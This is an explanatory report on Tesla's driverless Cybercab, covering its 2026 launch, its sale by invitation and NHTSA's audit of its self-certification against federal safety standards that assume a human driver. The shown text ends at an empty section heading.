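# Tesla's plan to sell the Cybercab and bring it to Dallas during a federal safety investigation

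## The Cybercab and US vehicle safety rules

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel or pedals, and software does all the driving. On October 21, 2026, Tesla said it aimed to get the car to customers by the end of the year and to start carrying passengers in it in Dallas in November. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, was already investigating how Tesla had certified the car as legal.

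### The car

Tesla assembles the Cybercab at its factory in Austin, Texas. Two people sit side by side on a bench, facing a large touchscreen, in a low gold-colored body with doors that swing outward and upward. Nobody has a driver's seat. In Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the company tells passengers that they may take either place and that the car has no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal. It has no side mirrors either, which Tesla points out to firefighters and police in Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) so that they can recognize the car. (Tesla also tells them there that the label certifying the vehicle sits on the "driver's" side door pillar, and puts the word in quotation marks.)

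The Cybercab's main sensors are cameras. Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, counted eight on the outside: one above the front grille, one above the rear license plate, two at the top of the windshield, one in each door pillar and one on each front fender. Condon (2026), in *A Storm of Cybercabs*, an Associated Press report on the car's launch, noted that Waymo, the market leader, and Amazon's Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Leaving out radar and lidar keeps the Cybercab cheap, but it also means that the case for the car's safety depends entirely on what software can work out from video.

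Tesla classes the Cybercab as "SAE level 4" on a six-step scale maintained by the engineering association SAE International. A level 4 car drives itself with no human help, but only under stated conditions. For Tesla's driverless cars, the main condition is that they operate inside a service area, a mapped zone that the company sets.

### From the unveiling to the first rides

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver) for years before Tesla had a Cybercab to show. In 2019 he predicted "over a million robotaxis on the road" by 2020 (Fortune, 2024), but that year passed without any. In April 2024 he announced that Tesla would reveal its robotaxi on August 8, then postponed the reveal, citing "an important design change".

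Tesla unveiled the Cybercab on October 10, 2024, at a film studio in Burbank, California. Musk arrived in one, Tesla showed 20 of them, and he told the crowd that they would be able to buy one for under $30,000. According to Cyprus Mail (2024), he also said that the car would eventually cost 20 cents a mile to run and would charge without a plug. He gave the timing as "before 2027" but added that he tended to be optimistic about timelines.

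Musk made a second, separate promise that evening. He expected Tesla to start "fully autonomous unsupervised" driving in Texas and California in 2025, in the Model 3 and Model Y, which are ordinary Teslas with steering wheels. Tesla had therefore committed to building a new car and to finishing the software the car would need to be usable.

Tesla built the first Cybercab roughly on schedule. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Tesla expected to start production in the first half of the year. On February 17, Tesla posted a picture of the first Cybercab off the Texas line, which TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* reproduced. In its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), Tesla still expected volume production later in the year. By July it was telling shareholders that the Texas plant could build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to WardsAuto, but that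 figure is the plant's capacity, not the number of cars built. When NHTSA opened its investigation in early September, it estimated that the inquiry covered about 1,000 cars.

The software came later. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Ys with a human supervisor in a front seat. It began rides without a supervisor aboard on January 22, 2026, but only in "a few" of the cars, according to a post by its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). If a handful of company-run taxis counts as keeping the promise, Tesla missed the 2025 date for Texas by about three weeks. Tesla had still not kept the promise to people who had bought a Model 3 or Model Y and were waiting for it to drive them unattended when the Cybercab went into service.

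That happened in Austin on September 3, 2026, though accounts of the first day differ a little. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch* described rides for a small group of invited shareholders and influencers before the service opened more widely. Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026), citing Business Insider, quoted Elluswamy as saying at the launch that "anyone can take rides", while Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4*, put the public opening at 5 p.m. the next day. The one-day difference hardly matters legally, because the regulator was responding to the start of commercial deployment, which Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) dated to September 3.

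Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* reported that Texas had authorized Tesla to run 314 vehicles without a driver, only 45 of which were Cybercabs. Engadget could not establish how many of the 45 were carrying passengers and how many were still testing. They amount to fewer than one in twenty of the 1,000 Cybercabs in NHTSA's estimate. Riders in Austin could not request a Cybercab; the app sent either a Cybercab or a Model Y, depending on party size and availability. In the service's other five cities (Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa), riders could get only a Model Y.

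The car was also not for sale. Tesla's website had a form for companies to express interest in a fleet, but Jewiss said this "is not the same as an order page". The $30,000 price had only been announced on stage in Burbank.

### How a car becomes legal

Every new car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set design and performance rules for features such as brakes, lights, wipers and mirrors. NHTSA writes the standards but does not inspect and approve new models. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the car complies, puts a certification label on the door pillar, and may then sell it.

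NHTSA describes its role after certification as oversight, in which it investigates vehicles that appear not to meet the standards. In *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, Condon (2026) explained that an audit is not automatic and that regulators look only into certifications they believe may break the rules.

"Certified" therefore means only that a car's maker vouches for it, whether NHTSA has studied the car closely or never looked at it. Opening an investigation also does not by itself take a car off the road, so Tesla could keep carrying passengers in the Cybercab and announce plans to sell it while the question of its legality was unresolved.

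For most new models, the manufacturer runs the tests that the standards prescribe, records the results and certifies the vehicle. Certifying the Cybercab is less straightforward because many of the standards, as Electrek pointed out, assume a human driver with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors. If a rule describes how a pedal must work and the car has no pedal, someone has to decide whether the car breaks the rule or falls outside it, and under self-certification the manufacturer decides first. Tesla holds that the Cybercab already complies and, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reported, that it therefore needs no exemption. An exemption is NHTSA's permission to sell or deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a named standard. On the day the rides began, NHTSA opened an audit query, which is an investigation into the basis on which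 a manufacturer certified a vehicle.

Other places check a model before it is sold. In the European Union, a public authority must approve it first, a system called type approval. Condon reported in September 2026 that Tesla had not received approval in most EU countries for drivers to use its driving software for customer cars. American owners had already been downloading the software and driving with it, and federal investigators were examining the crashes. Requiring approval in advance makes the manufacturer wait, sometimes for a product that would have been fine. The American system avoids this delay, but if the manufacturer has judged wrongly, the people in and around the car bear the risk until the regulator acts.

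Even in the US, manufacturers cannot certify everything themselves. For emissions, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Tesla had one for the Cybercab by June 2026. Some reports that month of the car "clearing certification" referred only to this certificate. It covers emissions and energy use, as EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP, Front-Wheel Drive* (2026) explains, and does not determine whether a car without a steering wheel may carry passengers.

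### Federal and state power

NHTSA regulates how manufacturers design and equip vehicles. The states largely govern how vehicles are used on public roads, through driver licensing, car registration and traffic law. As driverless cars arrived, some states also began to decide which companies may operate them. Since May 28, 2026, Texas has required companies that carry passengers commercially in self-driving cars to have authorization from its Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026).

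Tesla therefore needs both Texas authorization and a valid federal safety certification to operate the Cybercab in Dallas. Texas can authorize driverless cars, including those without driver controls, but it cannot decide whether they meet the federal brake standard. If NHTSA found that the Cybercab does not comply, the Texas authorization would not make the certification valid. Texas would not have to let the car operate even if NHTSA found no violation. In news reports about the Cybercab, "approved" or "authorized" often refers only to the state permission.

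### Supervised and unsupervised driving

Tesla sells driving software for its customer cars under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. The software can steer, change lanes and stop at lights, but "Supervised" means that the driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over, for example by braking if the car starts to roll through a red light. Condon listed several federal investigations of the software, including one into dozens of incidents in which Teslas using it ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

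In unsupervised driving, no human has to watch the road or take over, so a robotaxi passenger can read or look out of the window. Lincoln Daily News' *Elon Musk unveils Tesla's 'Cybercab,' plans to bring autonomous driving* quotes Musk describing it at the 2024 unveiling as driving "where you can fall asleep and wake up at your destination". Tesla's support staff can still speak to the rider through the car's microphone and speakers, and may look in through the cabin camera.

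The two differ in who has to be ready to act, so the same model of car can serve for both. In Austin, for example, Tesla ran Model Ys with a supervisor in the front seat for seven months, then removed the supervisor from some of them. If the software had done badly without a supervisor, Tesla could have put one back in the seat the next morning.

Tesla cannot rely on a rider to supervise the Cybercab, because a supervisor needs some means of correcting the car. A rider can touch "Pull Over" on the screen, make the same request in the app, or press a stop button between the ceiling lights, which ends the ride and calls support. In each case the software chooses where to stop and does the steering and braking. Tesla tells riders that in imminent danger they can pull the door lever all the way up, which releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can,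 although at highway speed it may pull over instead. Even with the lever, a rider who sees a cyclist the software has missed can only ask the car to stop, and cannot brake or swerve.

Even an attentive adult passenger cannot supervise a Cybercab's driving. Tesla can sell a Model Y now and leave the driving to its owner until the software can work without a driver, but a Cybercab cannot be used as a car until Tesla's software can drive it unsupervised on the roads where its owner wants to go.

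## What Tesla announced on October 21 and what it had done by December

Tesla executives described the company's plan to sell the Cybercab on an October 21, 2026 call with analysts after the third-quarter results. Lars Moravy, the vice president of vehicle engineering, said Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026), a Reuters report. He said the company would start small, learn about "delivery and ownership and fleet management of autonomous vehicles in customer hands", and sell more as it learned.

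*'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, by Hogan for the car site InsideEVs, quoted Moravy as saying that every Cybercab then coming off the Texas line went into Tesla's own robotaxi fleet. No buyer had a Cybercab seven weeks after the first rides in Austin.

Musk then played down sales to customers. He said Tesla would own "the vast majority" of Cybercabs and offer them as "transport as a service", while people would want to own the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster sports car. Hogan found this odd because Musk had long told buyers that a Tesla could pay for itself by giving rides on the company's app, and had pitched the Cybercab that way at its unveiling. Musk did not strictly contradict Moravy, since Tesla can sell a few Cybercabs and keep the rest. But Moravy had also told the analysts that Tesla would in time mainly deliver autonomous vehicles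 to its customers, starting with the Cybercab, which suggested a rather different business from the one Musk described.

Elluswamy, the head of AI, said that the Cybercab service would expand to Dallas the following month. He said Tesla could scale up manufacturing without much trouble because the Cybercab was "one of the easiest products" to build in quantity. "The key thing" for growth, he said, was to have the regulatory approvals to deploy the cars as fast as Tesla could produce them.

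It is unclear which approvals he meant. Tesla had certified the Cybercab itself, so by its own account it needed no further federal approval. He may have been thinking of state permissions like the one Texas requires, or of a federal decision that would end the dispute over the car's certification. Either way, Tesla was less relaxed about approvals than it had been at its November 2025 shareholder meeting. According to EVwire, Musk said there that he expected approvals to arrive at about the rate Tesla built Cybercabs and did not think they would hold the company back. He also thanked Waymo for clearing the regulatory path.

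Tesla carried out its plan to bring the Cybercab to Dallas, where the car was operating by early December. Tesla had made slower progress on its plan to sell the car.

### Who the first customers were to be

News outlets disagreed about who would receive the first cars. Moon (2026) wrote in Engadget's *Tesla Plans To Start Selling Cybercabs By The End Of The Year* that Tesla wanted to sell them to other transport companies. Reuters wrote that Tesla would sell them "to the public". Hogan described the buyers as private customers who would more or less be beta testers. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, imagined the cars in customers' driveways.

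In the passages that these outlets quote, Moravy said only "customers", and "ownership" and "in customer hands" suit a family and a taxi firm equally well. "Fleet management" best supports Engadget's reading, because a household with one car has no fleet to manage. The fleet form on Tesla's website also supports that reading. But "fleet management" fits private owners too if Tesla does the managing, since a few hundred privately owned Cybercabs would all depend on Tesla for their driving software and for rescue when they got stuck.

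Musk's remark about which cars people would want to own is slight evidence against households as the buyers, but it does not point to transport companies, because the alternative he described was Tesla keeping the cars. Both "the public" and "other transport companies" were therefore guesses that went beyond what Moravy had said. Potter was more cautious, describing the first deliveries as a small pilot through which Tesla would study what happens once its cars leave its direct control. He noted that Tesla had first raised the idea of outside buyers at its Austin event in September.

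The distinction matters because a company would need much more from Tesla than a household would. A household needs somewhere to charge the car, an insurance policy, and a way to get the car moving again if it gets stuck. A company carrying paying passengers needs those things for every car, and also has to run a taxi business. Hogan listed some of the work: charging, cleaning, maintenance, matching cars to ride requests, and keeping the right mix of vehicles. The last is awkward for a fleet made up only of Cybercabs, since a group of three would need two cars. In Texas the company would also need its own state authorization.

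Two further needs came up at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on December 3, one of which was insurance. An investor asked Musk whether Tesla would offer commercial cover for the Cybercab, to help people become owners and fleet operators. Musk did not commit to this in the reply reported by 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report on the meeting. He said Tesla was concentrating on expanding the use of the car with as close to zero casualties as possible.

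The other was remote assistance, in which company staff help a driverless car in difficulty over a data link. Musk said that when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff drive it like a radio-controlled car, and that it would be dangerous to open this ability to everyone on the internet. A household might manage with a simpler tool for an occasional problem, but a taxi company with 50 cars on the road could not leave passengers waiting while it worked out how to free one of them. It would presumably have to pay Tesla for the service or persuade Tesla to let the taxi company's own staff do the remote driving. It would also be competing with Tesla for riders while relying on Tesla for its cars, its software and possibly remote assistance. Some operators might accept those terms, but they would want a detailed contract first.

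None of the outlets that covered the call or the December meeting named a transport company that had ordered Cybercabs. The publicly known plan to sell to fleets therefore consisted of a form on a website, a phrase of Moravy's, and Engadget's interpretation of that phrase. Tesla may have been negotiating privately, but by early December it had announced no fleet customer and no terms for fleet sales.

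### From invitations to deliveries

On November 13, Tesla showed who its first customers would be by inviting selected individuals to order a Cybercab. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, reported for Fox Business the next day that the price was $29,990 plus a monthly subscription. The invitation was for personal use, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a report in a Chinese business daily. InsideEVs had therefore interpreted the call correctly. Reuters was right that individuals would be the buyers, but "the public" suggests an offer open to anyone, and only people Tesla had picked could order. The transport companies Engadget mentioned could not use the offer, because carrying paying passengers is not personal use.

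On October 21 Tesla stated an aim to sell the Cybercab, which commits it to very little. In November it began taking orders from certain people at a known price. The Fox Business headline's phrase "Goes on sale" fairly describes a car that some people can order, but readers could easily take it to mean that Tesla was already delivering cars, or that an ordinary customer could order one and expect it within a normal wait. By early December Tesla had only reached the stage of taking orders. 新浪汽车's *马斯克谈特斯拉Cybercab推广难题* (2026) gave December as the month in which the first buyers could expect their cars.

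At the December 3 meeting, Musk set a more definite but more modest target. *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're just gonna sell a few Cybercabs this month." CNBC reported, according to 凤凰网, that Tesla was not quite ready to sell the car to a mass market. Musk blamed the slow pace on the missing steering wheel and pedals, since an owner can't easily take over and drive a stuck Cybercab out.

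Tesla was still writing the software that would let owners free their own cars. Levin (2026), in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, quotes Musk as expecting it "in like a week or two". If he was right, Tesla would have the software between about December 10 and December 17. That would leave two to three weeks of the year to install it and hand over the cars, which is enough for a few cars if nothing goes wrong. But Musk has a poor record of meeting his timelines, and without this software a private owner could be stranded. Tesla could in principle deliver cars first and have its own staff rescue them until the software was ready. Musk did not propose this, and he told shareholders that Tesla wanted to be cautious about safety.

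Musk also gave a bet as a reason for not waiting until the new year. In 2024 Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, said he would shave his head if Tesla sold anyone a Cybercab for $30,000 or less by the end of 2026. "I do hate losing bets," Musk told the meeting. Landymore takes this as close to an admission that Musk had rushed the first deliveries to win. The remark may have been partly a joke, and Moravy had given the same deadline in October without mentioning any bet. Brownlee, who had ordered a Cybercab himself, argued that an offer by invitation fell short of the public availability Musk had promised. He also argued that the private-use condition defeated the car's purpose, which was to earn fares while its owner was not using it.

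The bet shows how little Tesla would have to do to meet the year-end target. Handing one car to one invited buyer on December 31 would achieve what Moravy said Tesla was trying to do and meet the "before 2027" timeline Musk gave in Burbank. The sale would still matter because, as Levin notes, it would be the first time anyone had sold the public a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. But it would be weak evidence that Tesla could support thousands of owners, and Musk put sales at scale only at "sometime next year".

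Tesla had not announced a first delivery by December 7, when Landymore still described the deliveries as something Musk was aiming for.

Tesla's delivery figures may not show when the first sale happens. Tesla said in its first-quarter shareholder letter that its all-time delivery count includes both new vehicles delivered to customers and unsupervised robotaxis it places in commercial operation, a definition it took from Musk's 2025 pay award. A Cybercab that Tesla uses to carry passengers in Austin can therefore raise the total even though nobody has bought it. Better evidence would be a buyer who has the car, or a plain statement from Tesla that it has handed one over to a buyer.

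### How many cars there could be

Tesla's factory was not the reason it sold only a few cars in December. In October 2025, nearly four months before the first Cybercab came off the line, De Lombaerde's *Musk Says Tesla Ready to Ramp Output* put the Texas plant's capacity at about 125,000 Cybercabs a year. Tesla can reach that rate only if the line runs as designed, suppliers keep up, and enough batteries arrive. Even then, Cybercabs would equal less than 8% of Tesla's 2025 deliveries, which add up to about 1.64 million in the quarterly figures in Tesla's letter.

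Tesla had not promised that rate at the start. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Musk's warning that early output of the Cybercab would be "agonizingly slow", and recalled Tesla's struggles with the Model 3. Musk had wanted to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, but Tesla got there only in the summer of 2018. The Cybercab's schedule also slipped in July, when Tesla dropped volume production from its plan for 2026.

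The number of Cybercabs Tesla had built is less certain. At the December 3 meeting Tesla said it had more than 1,000 in Texas, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that this figure is the company's own and unaudited. NHTSA had already estimated about 1,000 in early September, yet Hogan wrote in late October that Tesla had produced "a few hundred" for development. These figures may cover different groups of cars, since Hogan may have meant only development vehicles and Tesla's December figure excludes any Cybercabs in other states. If NHTSA's and Tesla's figures are both about right, Tesla added few Cybercabs in Texas that autumn.

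From the first Cybercab to the shareholder meeting, Tesla ran the plant at something like 1% of its rated capacity on average. The first car came off the line on February 17, about 41 weeks before the meeting. A thousand cars in that time is roughly 25 a week, whereas a plant making 125,000 a year would turn out about 2,400 a week. "More than 1,000" is a minimum, so the true rate was somewhat higher, but Tesla would have to have built several times that number for the average to be well above 1%.

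A thousand cars is still plenty for the sale of "a few". Tesla could presumably have supplied the first buyers from cars it already had, or from a day or two of production. Its own taxi service does not seem to have been short of cars either, at least at first, since Texas had authorized only 45 Cybercabs to run without a driver when the rides began in September. This fits Elluswamy's account, in which Tesla was limited by permission rather than by the number of cars.

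Musk gave a different explanation in December. Asked why Tesla's own driverless fleet did not cover a wider area, he said the company had to expand carefully and make sure the software could handle, for example, an especially dangerous intersection or a complicated railroad crossing. 凤凰网 includes this answer and his remarks about stuck cars, neither of which is about permits. If Musk was right, more approvals alone would not let Tesla deploy Cybercabs as fast as it could build them, because the software would still have to be good enough for each new area. Permits and software can both limit deployment, probably to different degrees in different places. The obstacle to private sales that Musk described most specifically in December was the unfinished software for owners.

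Musk told the meeting that he wanted Tesla eventually to build one Cybercab every 10 seconds, and suggested that it might one day build one every five. He did not say when Tesla would reach either rate. At one every 10 seconds, a plant running day and night would make more than three million cars a year, about 25 times the capacity Tesla has given for Texas and nearly double its total vehicle deliveries in 2025.

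## The federal investigation and Tesla's confidential answer

NHTSA had been investigating the Cybercab's certification for ten weeks when Tesla invited the first buyers to order one on November 13. Tesla had already answered the agency's questions but marked its entire answer confidential. The public can therefore read NHTSA's questions but not Tesla's justification for certifying a car with no brake pedal.

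### What an audit query is

An audit query concerns only a manufacturer's grounds for certifying a vehicle. NHTSA can open one without a crash or an injury. Opening one suggests that something about the certification looked doubtful, but it does not mean that the manufacturer has broken a rule.

In a defect investigation, NHTSA looks for a fault that makes a car unsafe, whether or not the car meets every federal safety standard. Compliance is a separate question, and the Cybercab could violate the brake standard by lacking a pedal even if it never hurt anyone. The Cybercab may also face a defect investigation. On October 9, the agency opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, drive too fast past schools. The petitioner sent links to three videos. The file lists no crashes or injuries,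 and NHTSA must first decide whether to grant the petition. No federal safety standard limits how fast driving software may go past a school, so a Cybercab could have this defect and still meet every standard.

NHTSA calls a car's failure to meet a standard a noncompliance. The manufacturer may discover and report it, or NHTSA may establish it. The manufacturer then normally recalls the cars, notifying owners and fixing them at its own expense. The failure can be small. In October 2025, Tesla recalled Cybertrucks because their front parking lights might be too bright under the federal lighting standard (NHTSA, *Front Parking Lights May Be Too Bright/FMVSS 108*, 2025).

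### From the first rides to the Special Order

NHTSA opened the Cybercab case, numbered AQ26002, with a one-page document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In it, the agency gave its estimate of 1,000 cars and said it would examine "the process and technical data on which Tesla relied". It singled out how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

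Tesla had told NHTSA that it would gradually add more cars and cities. On an earnings call that summer, according to Axios, Moravy said Tesla had been "open and honest" with the agency for years about the Cybercab and spoke of "a great relationship" with its administrator, Jonathan Morrison. NHTSA still investigated Tesla, and its announcement described the investigation as an "enforcement action".

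A week later, on September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) and gave it until September 30 to answer. The order was a means of getting information for the audit query, which is the investigation itself. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, called the order an escalation from "a request" to "a legal demand", and it was indeed stern. NHTSA's chief counsel signed it and addressed it to Tesla's head of litigation and a senior regulatory lawyer. A Tesla officer had to swear that the company had searched its documents diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

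The order also set out the penalties for not answering fully or truthfully. The fine is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. *NHTSA Orders Tesla to Prove Its Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Gil, 2026) and Lambert both reported the maximum, which readers could easily mistake for the fine for selling an illegal car. At one violation a day, Tesla would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum. The more serious threat is probably to individuals, because anyone who falsifies or withholds information can face up to 15 years in prison.

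### What NHTSA asked

NHTSA first asked how many Cybercabs were in the fleet, where Tesla ran them or expected to, what limits applied to their operation (speed, road type, time of day, weather) and what plans Tesla had for expansion. It also asked for a photograph of the certification label.

The next group of requests covered how Tesla had certified the car. Tesla had to list every standard to which it had certified the Cybercab, explain how it had decided which ones applied, and state whether it had relied on physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis. In Request 9, NHTSA demanded any evidence that the cars do not comply, including results that Tesla had set aside as invalid.

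In three requests, NHTSA asked whether a human can drive a Cybercab by attaching temporary controls to it, whether Tesla had counted such controls toward compliance, and how removing them afterwards could be lawful. Federal law forbids manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative, so if Tesla had certified the car with a steering wheel and pedals and then removed them to carry passengers, it would have to explain why that was allowed. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* points out that the order does not establish that Tesla did this. But NHTSA seems to have taken the possibility seriously. In the opening document it had described the car as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, and in many of the later requests it asked whether the answer would change with temporary controls installed.

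NHTSA then asked about individual rules that are hard to reconcile with the Cybercab's design. One requires turn signals that cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back. Others cover the display of the selected gear, the mirrors and the rear camera image. In Request 19, Carscoops reports, the agency quoted the brake standard: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." It reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify that a vehicle without a foot-operated brake meets that provision, and asked how the Cybercab complies.

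In response to Request 10, Tesla could argue that some standards do not apply to a car without a human driver, but it had to name each such standard, or part of one, and give its full reasons. According to Gil, NHTSA said in the final request that fully autonomous vehicles currently need an exemption to operate commercially and asked how the Cybercab complies without one.

Lambert concludes that NHTSA was asking Tesla to defend a certification the agency suspects is indefensible. The brake request and the final request support him, since in both NHTSA stated its own view of the law before asking for Tesla's. Request 10 is more neutral, showing that NHTSA expected the argument about inapplicable standards but not that the agency had already rejected it. A regulator's lawyers can also state a strong position in a demand for information and later settle for less.

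### Tesla's answer

According to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, which would have moved its deadline to late November. NHTSA gave it 30 more days, until October 30. Tesla announced its plan to sell the car nine days before that deadline.

The delay is weak evidence about the strength of Tesla's case, because Tesla had also sought extra time in a defect investigation of its FSD software. In that investigation, NHTSA (2026) gave it until April 13 to finish part of an answer originally due on January 19.

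Tesla answered the Special Order. The version in NHTSA's public file, which Rivers found in early November, consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA has the full answer and can use it, but the public cannot check whether Tesla relied on temporary controls, which standards it considers inapplicable, or what it wrote about the foot brake.

Manufacturers do ask for confidentiality in these cases. In another audit query, NHTSA (2026) noted that a manufacturer had asked it to keep whole documents confidential. Tesla went further and claimed confidentiality for its entire response. That is easier to justify for test data and engineering drawings than for a list of federal standards and Tesla's legal reasons for thinking they do not apply, although a rival planning a car without pedals would want to read those too. NHTSA can reject a claim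 of confidentiality, so parts of the response may still become public.

The people Tesla invited to order in November had to decide whether to buy a car whose legality was in dispute, and they could read only the regulator's side.

### Whether Tesla may sell the car in the meantime

The audit query does not stop Tesla from selling Cybercabs. NHTSA did not order Tesla to halt sales or rides when it opened the case. When Reuters reported the sales plan in October, the agency declined to comment, according to Claims Journal.

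The sales could be illegal under a law that applies with or without the query. As quoted in NHTSA's Special Order, it forbids anyone to "manufacture for sale, sell, offer for sale" or introduce into interstate commerce a car that does not comply with the standards. Tesla can sell the Cybercab during the investigation if the car complies, but otherwise each sale breaks the law, even though no authority has yet said so. Because the law also covers offers, it would presumably apply to the November invitations as well as the first delivery.

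Tesla might not avoid the problem by keeping the cars instead of selling them, either, because NHTSA opened the case over paid rides when nobody could buy a Cybercab.

### What NHTSA could do next

Tesla's reply appears to be the latest public step in the case. NHTSA had not announced any finding of a violation by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and nothing reported by early December suggested that it had found one.

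If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning, it can close the query. Tesla could then keep running its own Cybercabs and selling them to others, and the first buyers would have much less to worry about. But closing the query would not mean the government had approved the car, and it would not affect the school-zone petition.

NHTSA could instead ask follow-up questions, which seems likely because it made 21 requests and Tesla's sworn answer probably runs to many documents. The agency's dispute with Zoox over a similar certification lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios. If the Cybercab case took as long, it would run until the autumn of 2028. Tesla could keep carrying passengers and delivering cars in the meantime, but each new Cybercab would add to the number it might have to recall.

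If Tesla reported that the Cybercab did not comply with federal safety standards, or if NHTSA made that finding and it stood, Tesla could not lawfully sell more Cybercabs of the same design or add them to its service unless it changed the cars or obtained an exemption. It would also have to recall the Cybercabs already on the road. Tesla could contest an NHTSA finding before the agency and in court.

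The severity of a recall would depend on which standard the car had failed. If an indicator were missing, Tesla might be able to add it to the touchscreen with a software update. It could bolt on mirrors. A foot brake would be harder to add, because Tesla would have to fit a pedal, connect it to the brakes and let passengers press it in a car designed to drive itself. Federal law also lets a manufacturer replace a recalled car or refund its price, less depreciation. A refund might be the realistic outcome for a private owner, and at $29,990 a car, Tesla could refund ten buyers for less than $300,000. Its own fleet would cost it much more, because it has no one to refund for those cars and could have to rebuild or stop using a thousand or so of them.

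After a noncompliance, Tesla could avoid a recall only by petitioning NHTSA to excuse the failure on the ground that it has no real bearing on safety. Tesla could argue that a brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives. In April 2024, it filed such a petition for Model 3 and Model Y cars that did not fully meet a paragraph of the lighting standard, and NHTSA (2026) denied it more than two years later. NHTSA would surely examine a missing brake pedal more closely than a lighting detail.

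The agency could also seek penalties. Besides fines for failing to answer the Special Order, federal law sets civil penalties for selling noncompliant cars and counts each car as a separate violation. False certification is also an offense, but only if the manufacturer, "in exercising reasonable care", had reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading. Tesla could defend itself by showing that it studied the standards carefully and reached an honest, even if mistaken, view. That defense may be weaker for cars it certified after September 10, when NHTSA told it in writing that a car without a foot-operated brake does not meet the brake standard.

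## Whether rules written for drivers apply to a car without one

Federal law requires a manufacturer to certify that its car meets the "applicable" safety standards, and Tesla's case for the Cybercab probably depends on that word. If the rules on brake pedals and mirrors do not apply to a car that nobody drives, Tesla did not have to meet them. NHTSA accepted some similar reasoning from Google a decade ago, but has since held that a car needs a brake pedal even if software does the driving.

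### The argument and where it comes from

Tesla has made very little of the argument public. It told NHTSA that it had certified the first Cybercabs to "all applicable" standards and, according to Fortune (2026), said before the launch that it had relied on self-certification. It gave its reasons in the answer it marked confidential, so outsiders have had to guess at them. The day after the launch, Electrek wrote as if Tesla had already decided that some standards do not apply to a car without human controls. Eleven days later Lambert, on the same site, more accurately called this the core of Tesla's "likely defense".

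As outsiders reconstruct it, the argument runs like this:

1. A manufacturer has to certify a car only to the standards that apply to it.
2. Some standards regulate parts that a driver uses, or things that a driver has to see and reach.
3. The Cybercab has no driver.
4. Those standards therefore do not apply to the Cybercab.

The law requires a manufacturer to certify a vehicle only to the standards that apply to it. Each standard lists the types of vehicle it covers, so a sedan doesn't have to meet a rule for school buses. But the Cybercab is a passenger car, and the brake standard covers passenger cars. Tesla therefore has to claim that a requirement inside a standard lapses when the part it describes would have no use. Google asked NHTSA to accept that claim in 2015, and the agency did not.

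Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported instead in April that Tesla had designed the car to meet updated standards that already allow for driverless vehicles. That would be a much simpler defense, but in September NHTSA was still working on the updates Tesla would need to the rules for brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors.

Tesla has a commercial reason to argue that the standards do not apply, because an exemption would cover only a few thousand cars a year. In Claims Journal's *Musk’s Vow to Make Lots of Robotaxis Conflicts With US Rules* (2024), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said exemptions "aren't a viable route for a mass manufacturer" unless Congress raises the limit.

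### Who counts as the driver

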